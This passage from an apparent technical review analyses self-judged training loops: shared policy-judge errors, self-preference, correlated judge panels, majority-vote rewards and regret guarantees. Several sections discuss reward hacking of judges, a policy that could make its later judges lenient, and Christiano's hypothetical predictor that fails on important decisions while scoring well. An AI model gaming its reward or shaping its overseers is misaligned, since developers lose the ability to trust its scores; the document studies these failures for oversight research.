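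An overestimate like this cancels out of the measured gain if it is the same for the old and new policies. But the measured gain is too low when the policy corrects an error that the judge still makes. Suppose the policy and the judge share the same wrong answer on 10 percent of questions, and the judge catches all the policy's other errors. If true accuracy is 80 percent, the measured score is 90 percent. If the policy then corrects half of the shared errors, its accuracy rises to 85 percent. The judge accepted the old wrong answers to those questions but rejects the new correct ones, so the score falls to 85 percent, a measured gain of −5 points when the true gain is 5.

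The judge's average error has fallen from 10 points to zero, but training would undo the improvement because each corrected answer gets a lower reward than the mistake it replaced.

Some remedies for exploitation are useless or even harmful against errors that the judge and the policy share. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy also helps preserve the starting policy's errors. Making the judge solve the problem first, which worked well in Zhou's experiment, doesn't help if the judge reaches the same wrong answer as the policy.

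### How a false belief passes from round to round

If the policy π_(t−1) usually gives a particular wrong answer to a question, the judge J_t built from it tends to accept that answer and reject the right one. Training then makes the wrong answer more common in π_t, and J_(t+1), built from π_t, accepts it even more readily.

A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the policy gives the wrong one with probability p. The judge is a copy that solves the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. A wrong answer appears with probability p and passes with probability p, while a right answer appears and passes with probability 1 − p each time. If the next policy imitates the accepted answers, its probability of being wrong is

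p′ = p² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

Each round squares the odds of a wrong answer. Over three rounds, a policy that starts out wrong 60 percent of the time becomes wrong 69, 84 and then 96 percent of the time, while one that starts at 40 percent falls to 31, 16 and then 4 percent.

The loop therefore strengthens whichever answer was already more common. This improves the policy on questions where that answer is right, which probably explains much of the early improvement in Rentschler and Roberts' run. The policy gets worse on the other questions, but the judge's scores look the same in both cases.

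The judge can stop a false belief from passing to the next round if it has something the policy lacked, such as a search tool, a calculator or a person's correction. Giving the judge more time or running more copies of it helps if the model would reach the right answer by working longer, but not if it would keep the false belief however long it worked. Using an unrelated model as the judge helps if its false beliefs differ from the policy's.

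The policy may also fail to learn the judge's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already specialized in the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models started at 75.1 percent accuracy, 4.1 points below their supervisors, and gained 7.4 points. After training only on the supervisors' labels, they correctly answered 71.9 percent of the test questions that the supervisors got wrong but that the larger models could get right when trained on true answers, so they had not simply copied the supervisors' errors.

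The gain was smaller on tasks where the supervisor and student made more similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. This is discouraging for a loop in which the supervisor is the student's own previous version. However, the experiment trained the student to imitate labels, and reinforcement learning from a judge's scores might behave differently.

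### How similar models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question incorrectly. They tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

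Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random choice implies. But on the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer also added 6.6 points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6, with other factors held constant. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers adjusted for developer, architecture and size.

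Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, grading other models against each judge's own answers. The judges generally overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had missed themselves. If the judge were a frozen copy of the starting policy, it would give that policy a nearly perfect score, and any mistake the policy later corrected would lower its score.

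Goel and colleagues measure similarity with a statistic called CAPA, which adjusts for the fact that accurate models agree often just by being right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement takes into account the probability each model gives to every option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. For example, two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions would agree on about 65 percent by chance. If they agree on 85 percent, κ is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.57. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

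Nine judge models marked written answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 percent to 41. The correlation between similarity and score, adjusted for accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. The researchers could not show that similarity caused the higher scores, because they could not change a model's similarity without also changing its abilities.

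They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

The trend seems to have continued in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second test set, on safety, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.29. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair barely changed the frontier models' RewardBench result.

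The three judges were correct about 92 percent of the time, so the RewardBench figure is based on roughly 30 errors per judge. Some of those may be mistakes in the test set's labels, which would make accurate judges appear to err together. The cause of the correlation is also unknown. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned small judges with reinforcement learning, the judges' errors became slightly less correlated, but the run was short and used little data.

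### Corrections that a judge misses

If a judge shares the policy's limits, it should be worst at recognizing improvements that the policy could not have made alone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this with answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash created 2,000 damaged answers by inserting four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every damaged answer twice, once without help and once with simulated user feedback that explained how to fix the error.

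When Gemini 3 Flash made the revisions, feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3 to 95.6 percent. Yet the judge, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8 percent of comparisons and the one made with feedback in 27.2 percent, with the rest tied. The judge's preference and the rate of correct repairs moved in opposite directions, as in the example of the corrected false beliefs.

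Revisions made without feedback may have been better in other ways, so the researchers also looked at the 205 cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error. The judge chose that revision in 54.6 percent of them. When the much weaker Qwen3-8B made the revisions, the same judge chose correctly in 80.9 percent of such cases, but Qwen3-8B did so in only 67.6 percent when judging its own revisions.

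In the most direct test, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions. It recognized the fixed answer in 87.7 percent of cases where it could repair the damage without feedback, and in 72.2 percent of cases where it needed feedback.

Some of these misses don't come from false beliefs. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed the judge an original answer beside a damaged but otherwise identical version, it preferred the original at least 96 percent of the time. It could usually detect the error but often gave it too little weight when the answers also differed in style and structure. The judge did worse on requests from real conversations, choosing the fixed answer in 34 percent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54 percent for Qwen. Those figures are less reliable because the automated check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human reviewers.

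In a training loop, outside information can therefore improve an answer without raising its score. If developers let the policy use users' corrections in its answers but have a related model score those answers, training may discard much of what the users contributed.

### Judges that favor their own answers

Judges can also prefer the kinds of answers the policy produces. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, even when the names were hidden. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of rankings. Judges also favored answers from their own model family by about the same amount.

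Part of what looks like self-preference is ordinary poor judgment. A model that gets a question wrong is often also bad at grading it, and may pick its own wrong answer for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge favored both equally, it showed no special preference for its own.

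In repeats of four earlier studies with this control, only about half of the original findings remained statistically significant. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B assigned an average probability of 37.6 percent to its own inferior answers being better, but only 4.9 points of that remained after the control. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, 11.9 of 22.3 points remained. So some models do prefer their own answers, but the raw figures can greatly exaggerate how much.

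These preferences can spread through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained two small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. For each pair of judges, they measured how far a judge's win rate for the student trained on its own answers exceeded the two judges' average for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess averaged 24 percent with one small model and 28 percent with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the effect depends heavily on the models involved. It also grew with the share of training data that came from the judge's model.

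Self-preference can make measured improvement higher or lower than true improvement. A judge that scores answers one at a time rewards a policy for keeping its predecessor's style. If π_(t−1) is both the opponent and the judge, it would tend to favor its own answers, so the score could understate a true gain.

### Why more judges help little

How much a panel of judges helps depends on how correlated its members' errors are. Suppose n judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between pairs. Their average error has variance

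(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

A panel of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth, often called its effective votes:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent judges (9/4.52). A hundred would be equivalent to 2.24, and no number of judges could exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.27.

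In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured that correlation of 0.44 for nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. The panel's majority vote was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for its best member. But developers need known answers to find out which member is best.

On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges of the same accuracy. The correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are differences of interpretation. But even where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

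Extra thinking time is one of the main ways to amplify a judge. In this case, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy.

Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem either. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from two companies, which fits with Zhou's finding that answers trained to pass a Qwen judge also fooled Llama and Gemma judges. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for products sold online. The error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The panel's 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed every individual judge.

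Mixing strong and weak models adds more independence. These are the results that Hossain and colleagues report for the 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
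| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The full panel had the highest number of effective votes, but a panel of only the three strongest models was more accurate. Effective votes measure how much averaging reduces random variation, so a panel of independent but poor judges can score well.

An average correlation can also hide the errors that every judge makes, which matter most. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 leading models in its pool failed on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder one, far more than a standard statistical model based on their average correlation predicted. Even a few such questions are enough for a policy in training to find answers that no judge on the panel will reject.

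*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges make. If every judge overrates an answer by 0.3, the scores are the same as if the answer were 0.3 better and the judges had no common error. Detecting the error therefore requires further assumptions or outside evidence, such as an audit with known answers. Disagreement among judges reveals only the errors that differ between them, which averaging already reduces.

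Their main guarantee is for best-of-n sampling, with K candidate answers and the judges' average score deciding the winner. Let v be the variance of the judges' average error, assuming normally distributed errors. Apart from any constant bias on the question,

expected overrating of the winner ≤ √(2v log K),

and the winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount on average. With 16 candidates and errors of variance 1, the limit on overrating is 2.35 for one judge and 0.78 for nine independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 it is 1.67, and even an unlimited number of such judges would only bring it down to 1.56.

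The guarantee requires scores on a common, calibrated scale and errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. It also requires either that the candidates come from a fixed distribution or that the limit on errors still holds after the search has adapted to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab note that this last condition can fail when the policy and its judges evolve together, so the guarantee doesn't cover a loop of many rounds.

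In a test on grade-school mathematics, a panel of five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and it overrated its choices less. No weighting of the judges clearly beat a plain average. The model writing the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger policies.

### Majority vote as a judge

The easiest panel to set up is the policy itself, sampled many times. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model writes 64 answers to a question, the most common final answer becomes the label, and each answer that matches the label earns a reward. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses TTRL as the baseline for its own method.

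Taking more samples identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives one wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer otherwise, a majority vote over 64 samples is wrong more than 90 percent of the time.

TTRL can work even when many of its labels are wrong. It uses the most common answer to a question as the label. Suppose that answer is wrong and makes up 30 percent of the samples, the right answer makes up 10 percent, and other wrong answers make up the rest. TTRL wrongly rewards the 30 percent and wrongly gives nothing to the 10 percent, but it correctly gives nothing to the other 60 percent, so 60 percent of its rewards are accurate. That share falls as training concentrates the answers on the wrong label. Once 90 percent of the samples give the common wrong answer, at most 10 percent of the rewards can be accurate.

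Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL on competition mathematics, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 95 to 80 percent, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70 percent. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose from 53.5 to 65.1 percent, but consensus gave the model no way to recover on questions where its most common answer was wrong.

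CoVerRL adds a second check by the same model. The model writes 32 answers and takes the most common one as the provisional label. It then checks the reasoning behind up to eight of the answers that match this label. The question stays in training only if the model accepts more than half of them. On the remaining questions, the model learns to give the majority answer, to approve solutions that reach it, and to reject a solution that reaches the least common answer. It also practices revising solutions it rejected.

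The verifier learns from the same imperfect votes it is supposed to check. This can work because most of the labels are right, so the majority's reasoning it learns to approve is usually sound. Training on those questions may then help the verifier spot bad reasoning on others.

CoVerRL outperformed TTRL on average across three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. Depending on the model, it led by 2.7 to 3.8 points on the first attempt and by 4.7 to 5.9 points after the model had checked and revised its answers. These are true gains because the researchers computed them from known answers. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct labels rose from 75 to 88 percent during training, and more than 90 percent of rewards remained accurate.

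The full method, which trains the verifier, reached 69.0 percent first-attempt accuracy on MATH500. With the verifier frozen, accuracy was 64.6 percent, about the same as with TTRL. Simply dropping questions with weak majorities helped at first, but the advantage faded as the model's answers became more uniform. Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples also seems to matter. A related method that did not do this, and that also used a different training algorithm, ended up with a verifier that rejected nearly everything, and accuracy collapsed.

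Even after training, the verifier caught only about half of the wrong answers, up from 22 percent, while rejecting about 5 percent of the correct ones. When it misses a wrong majority answer, the model learns both to give that answer and to approve it. When it catches one, it removes the question from training, so a correct minority answer still earns no reward. CoVerRL can therefore stop reinforcing a wrong answer, but it can correct one only indirectly, through what the model learns from other questions.

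## Why regret can shrink while performance stalls

Many theoretical results about learning guarantee low regret. When the benchmark comes from the previous policy, a learner can have low regret and still perform poorly, even if every judge scores answers perfectly.

### Regret by the judge's score and regret in true value

Suppose that the benchmark B_t is the previous policy with extra time and copies, and that training tries to make π_t as good as B_t. If the judge J_t scores both, the developers see a regret of J_t(B_t) − J_t(π_t). Each score is true value plus judge error, so the regret in true value is

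U(B_t) − U(π_t) = [J_t(B_t) − J_t(π_t)] + [e_t(π_t) − e_t(B_t)].

If the judge scores both π_t and B_t at 0.70 but overrates π_t by 0.12 and B_t by 0.02, the measured regret is zero although the true regret is 0.10. Training tends to produce this pattern because it raises the judge's error on π_t and does not change B_t. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* makes a similar point about reward models. Sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but a reward model with low error on its own data can still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because training shifts the policy away from that data.

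Suppose now that the developers can measure true regret. Let U* be the best attainable value. Adding and subtracting U(B_t) gives

U* − U(π_t) = [U* − U(B_t)] + [U(B_t) − U(π_t)].

Regret is the gap between the benchmark's value and the policy's value, and a regret guarantee bounds only that gap. If the best attainable value U* is 1, the benchmark is worth 0.55 and the policy is worth 0.50, the regret is only 0.05, but the policy is 0.50 short of U*.

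If the benchmark is the best attainable policy, the first bracket is zero and low regret means good performance. At the other extreme, the benchmark B_t is the previous round's policy, π_(t−1). Regret is then the true gain with its sign reversed, so a policy that never changes has zero regret in every round. A policy that gets worse also lowers its next benchmark. For example, if a policy's value starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.10/t in each round t, its regret in round 100 is only 0.001, but its value has fallen to 0.28.

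The regrets sum to the total loss of 0.52, so adding them up would reveal this decline. That check stops working once the benchmark is an amplified policy.

### A loop that stalls halfway

An amplified benchmark is better than the last policy, so the loop can make progress despite some regret. Suppose the best attainable value is 1 and x_t is the distance between π_t and that value. In each round, amplification closes a share a of the remaining distance, and training then loses d because the new policy does not fully match the amplified one:

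x_t = (1 − a)x_(t−1) + d.

Progress stops when the gain from amplification, ax, equals the loss d, which happens at x = d/a. With a = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the policy stalls at a distance of 0.5. In each later round, amplification raises its value from 0.50 to 0.55 and training brings it back to 0.50, so the regret is only 0.05.

A policy that starts at 0.20 climbs toward 0.50, but one that starts at 0.80 falls toward it. In the second case, amplification raises the policy to 0.82, training lowers it to 0.77, and the decline continues with the same regret of 0.05.

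Now suppose that a and d both halve every round, starting from 0.1 and 0.05, and that the first policy is worth 0.20:

| Round | Value of benchmark | Value of new policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2800 | 0.2300 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.2685 | 0.2435 | 0.0250 |
| 3 | 0.2624 | 0.2499 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.2577 | 0.2546 | 0.0031 |
| 10 | 0.2562 | 0.2561 | 0.0001 |

Regret goes to zero while the policy settles at about 0.256, partly because the benchmark gets worse. The total regret over all rounds is only 0.10, so a bound on the total would not reveal the problem either.

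If the developers could keep a at 0.1 while d halved, each round would have the same regret as before, but the policy would reach 0.68 after ten rounds and more than 0.99 after fifty. A loop that nearly reaches the best attainable value can therefore have the same regrets as one that stops at a quarter of it.

Even with no regret (d = 0), the policy in the weaker loop would settle at about 0.35 if a kept halving, because amplification would weaken too quickly. The policy approaches 1 if the sum of the values of a grows without limit and d becomes small relative to a.

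Amplification could plausibly weaken, since extra time helps less once the policy has learned what it previously needed that time to work out. Regret gives developers information only about d, but they can estimate a by comparing π_(t−1) with its amplified version on questions with known answers.

### Guarantees against a comparison class

Christiano's essay *Online guarantees and AI control* uses regret to define a good predictor. A developer chooses a comparison class, such as every strategy a living human could carry out, and assumes that the predictor does almost as well as the best member. A batch guarantee covers only new questions from the same distribution as the training data. An online guarantee covers any sequence of questions, and the predictor's total score must be close to that of the best fixed member of the class. Christiano prefers online guarantees because systems in use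 usually face questions that differ from their training data.

The feedback affects how close the scores can be. In prediction, the learner can use the correct answer to work out how well every member of the class would have done, so regret grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. If the learner has to try a strategy to find out how good it is, regret generally grows in proportion to the size. For a million strategies, leaving out constants, regret is roughly 14 in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second.

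Christiano describes a predictor that satisfies an online guarantee but fails whenever it matters. It predicts trivial details better than any human can, and these gains offset its errors in important decisions.

Suppose there are 9,900 trivial questions and 100 important ones, each worth one point. The best human strategy gets half of the trivial questions and 90 of the important ones right, for 5,040 points. A predictor that gets 60 percent of the trivial questions right and every important one wrong scores 5,940, so it has no regret against any human strategy.

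Christiano considers such behavior unnatural, but the guarantee does not rule it out. A milder version could arise without adversarial behavior if a policy improves on common questions while getting worse on rare ones.

To fix this, Christiano proposes building the comparison class from the predictor itself, so that the class includes every simple modification of the predictor. The class then includes a human who consults the predictor on trivial questions and uses ordinary judgment on important ones. In the example, this human scores 6,030, so the predictor now has a regret of 90. A guarantee of nearly zero total regret would rule out this predictor.

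The remedy prevents a predictor from wasting an ability that a simple modification could use, but it does not protect rare decisions if the guarantee covers only the average. A regret of 90 points over 10,000 questions is 0.009 per question, so a guarantee that allows 0.01 per question still permits all 100 important errors. Developers could give important questions more weight, but only if they knew in advance which ones were important.

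Christiano's later essay *low stakes alignment* avoids this problem by considering only settings in which no single decision matters much. Developers keep retraining the system on new data, and the mistakes it makes while adapting do little harm in total. The resulting claim about average performance resembles an online regret bound. Such bounds hold for convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, but researchers can usually prove little of interest about neural networks.

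The remedy, which Christiano calls unsatisfying, also does not control the first bracketed term of the decomposition, because a class built from the predictor is a self-derived benchmark. If the human and the predictor share a false belief, the human will probably still hold it after consulting the predictor.

Regret also depends on the feedback. If developers train a predictor on people's answers, it may learn to predict what people would answer, even where they are wrong. Developers cannot tell from low regret on those answers whether the predictor has learned what people would answer or what is true.

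### Judges that a different policy would have produced

Regret is also hard to interpret when the policy influences its later judges. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) studies a learner whose loss in each round can depend on all its earlier actions. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with that of an alternative, but calculates both from the environment's responses to the learner's actual actions. In a training loop, this means scoring an alternative policy with the judges that the actual policy produced, although the alternative would have produced different ones.

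Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret instead. Let X_1, …, X_T be the learner's actions, and let f_t be the loss in round t as a function of all actions so far. Then

policy regret = expected total of f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − min over y of the total of f_t(y, …, y).

The second total is the loss the learner would have suffered by choosing y from the beginning.

A learner can keep ordinary regret low by making all the alternatives do badly. Suppose developers can choose between two training datasets in round 1, and the first leads to a series of judges that cannot tell good answers from bad. If they choose it, every later training decision works equally badly, so ordinary regret stays at zero. But policy regret grows every round, because the other dataset would have avoided the problem. Arora and colleagues used an example of this form to prove that if the environment can remember everything,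 no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

If the environment remembers only the last m actions, a learner can do better by repeating each action for a block of more than m rounds and learning from the average loss over the block. An algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like √T then has policy regret that grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

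A bad decision in round 1 can affect every later judge. The developers build J_t only from π_(t−1), but the weights of π_(t−1) carry the effects of all earlier training. The positive result applies only if those effects disappear after a limited number of rounds.

Low policy regret is not always desirable either. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano distinguishes doing well when the scoring rule is fixed from doing well when it responds to the agent's actions, and considers the first more useful for controlling AI. A likely reason is that the second rewards an agent for influencing whoever scores it. If the payoff is the judge's score, a policy could achieve low policy regret by making its later judges lenient, so policy regret is a good measure of success only if the payoff is true value.

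Retraining can even drive regret to zero at the worst possible model. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of models that change the data they are later tested on, calls a model performatively stable if it is optimal for the data that its own use produces. The survey compares stable models to echo chambers because the resulting data give no reason to change the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can have the highest possible loss when its effect on the data is counted.

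In a small example, a model has one adjustable number θ, the environment has a number z, and the score is θz − θ²/2. After each retraining, z moves to 0.75θ. At θ = 1 and z = 0.75, the score is 0.25. Retraining picks the best θ for the current z, which is 0.75, and raises the score to 0.281. Then z moves to 0.5625 and the score drops to 0.141. In every later round, retraining again raises the score and the change in z then lowers it by more. Regret against the best θ for the current z goes to zero, but so does the actual score, and zero is the lowest score possible at any stable point, where z = 0.75θ.

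Imitation learning has a related problem. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) studies a method that gathers new data with the current policy, then fits the next policy to all the data so far. The policy imitates an expert, which can be the policy it started from. The usual guarantee is that at least one policy in the sequence is good, but the last one may not be.

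In one example, a policy is a single number x with a loss of 81x², so the best policy is x = 0. Starting from 1, the method produces 10, 55 and 220, and the loss rises from 81 to about 3.9 million. Each new policy fits the existing data as well as possible but shifts the next data much further away. When changes in the policy have a weaker effect on the data, the same method converges to the best policy. Developers who keep only the latest policy therefore need evidence that this effect is weak, and a bound on average regret does not provide it.

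### Errors that cancel and errors that build up

Two results from reinforcement learning show how the error in each step can be small while the overall error is large. The first concerns value functions, which estimate the total reward a policy will collect from a given situation onward. Rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, for each step into the future. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of the current situation equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next situation. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides when a model's estimates replace the true values. Developers can compute it, but they usually cannot compute the value error, which is the difference between an estimate and the true value.

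Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed that the first is a poor guide to the second. The two are related by

Bellman error = value error now − γ × expected value error next.

If γ = 0.99 and every estimate is 100 too high, the Bellman error is only 100 − 99 = 1. Estimates that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low give Bellman errors of the same average size, even though the estimates are a hundred times closer to the true values. Errors in the same direction mostly cancel, as they do when a judge and a policy share a false belief.

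Missing data can hide the error completely. Suppose there are no rewards, so every true value is zero, and the discount factor is 0.99. If a model assigns a value of 99 to a situation in the data and 100 to the next situation, which is missing from the data, the Bellman error on the data is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues compared two methods on simulated robots. One minimized the Bellman error directly by adjusting both sides of the equation. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, adjusted only the current estimates and took the next state's values from a frozen earlier version. On the noisiest humanoid data, direct minimization had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, compared with 484 for fitted Q-evaluation. But direct minimization's values were off by 63 percent of the average true value, compared with 10 percent for fitted Q-evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate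 on every dataset gathered by a noisy version of the policy.

The first method resembles a loop in which the policy and judge share weights, since a change in the judge can bring the two into agreement. A small Bellman error still limits the value error. If the Bellman error averages 1 over everything the policy does and γ = 0.99, the average value error is between about 0.5 and 100.

The second result concerns approximate policy iteration, which is close to the training loop in structure. Each round estimates the values of the current policy with an error of at most ε, then builds a new policy that takes the actions with the highest estimated values. In the long run, the policy can fall short of the best one by at most

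2γε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the distance from the best policy, 2γε/(1 − γ)², is 198, nearly 20,000 times the error in the estimates. Scherrer and Lesner (2012) explain in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that some problems reach this limit. A new policy can be worse than its predecessor by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 1.98 here, so regret against the previous policy can stay below 2 while the distance from the best policy approaches 198.

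In the problem that reaches the limit, the states form a line and the best policy moves along it without penalty. The penalty for staying in place grows the further out the state is. In each round, there is just one state where errors make staying look as good as moving, and it is one state further out than in the round before. The errors have to fall in exactly the wrong places, so 198 is a worst case. Scherrer and Lesner also showed that keeping all the earlier policies and following them in rotation reduces the long-run bound to 1.98.

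### What guarantees for self-rewarding training bound

The proofs in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concern training with the current policy's log-probabilities as the reward. The paper presents its main theorem as a guarantee that performance improves, but the theorem bounds how often the final policy is unsure of its own favorite answer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of questions on which π_T gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

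[1/(gδ√n)] × [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here n is the number of training examples per round and T is the number of rounds. The constant c is the lowest probability that any policy in the sequence gives to its most likely answer on any question, and g is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. For the starting policy, κ_0 is the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer, so it is large when the policy gives that answer low probability.

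The effect of the starting policy shrinks exponentially. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each round divides the second term by about 3.3, so a model that starts with low confidence can reach high confidence within a few rounds.

However, a model can be confident without being correct. A model that answered "42" to every question with certainty would satisfy the bound perfectly. In the decomposition, the benchmark is a policy that always gives π_T's most likely answer to each question. The theorem bounds how far π_T is from always giving that answer, but the bound does not include the answer's value.

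The theorem's assumptions are demanding, even for a result about confidence. The class of models must contain the exact solution to each round's training problem. The theorem also takes c and g as minimums over every question and every round, so it assumes that policies not yet trained will have some confidence in their answers. For long answers, c can be tiny. If the favorite answer has 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003 and 1/√c is about 194. With g = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the bound falls below 1 only with about 15 million examples per round, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

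Whether greater confidence improves accuracy depends on the starting model. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the term "sharpening" for training a model on its own judgments. This cannot create information the model lacks, but it can make existing knowledge easier to use. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most likely answer can be very hard. Sharpening trains the model to produce that answer directly.

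With log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the exact solution to the training problem is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β).

For β = 1, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, as in the earlier model of a judge that accepts only answers matching its own. More rounds of exact training therefore only make the starting model's most likely answer more likely.

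A fully sharpened model answers a question correctly exactly when the starting model's most likely answer was right. Suppose that on 70 percent of questions the starting model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. On the rest, it gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent. Sharpening raises its accuracy from 48 to 70 percent. If the shares of questions were swapped, accuracy would fall from 32 to 30 percent, but the sharpened model would be just as confident.

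Huang and colleagues found that the answers a model gives high probability are often good. They sampled 50 answers per question from several models on mathematics, science and logic tasks, and picked the most probable of each model's 50. For every combination of model and task, this beat a single random sample. It often also beat greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most likely next token at each step. But accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was poor at the task or because the most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

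After training on the selected answers, Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, also improved on its original greedy accuracy, by 19 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems but only 2 percent on grade-school ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run.

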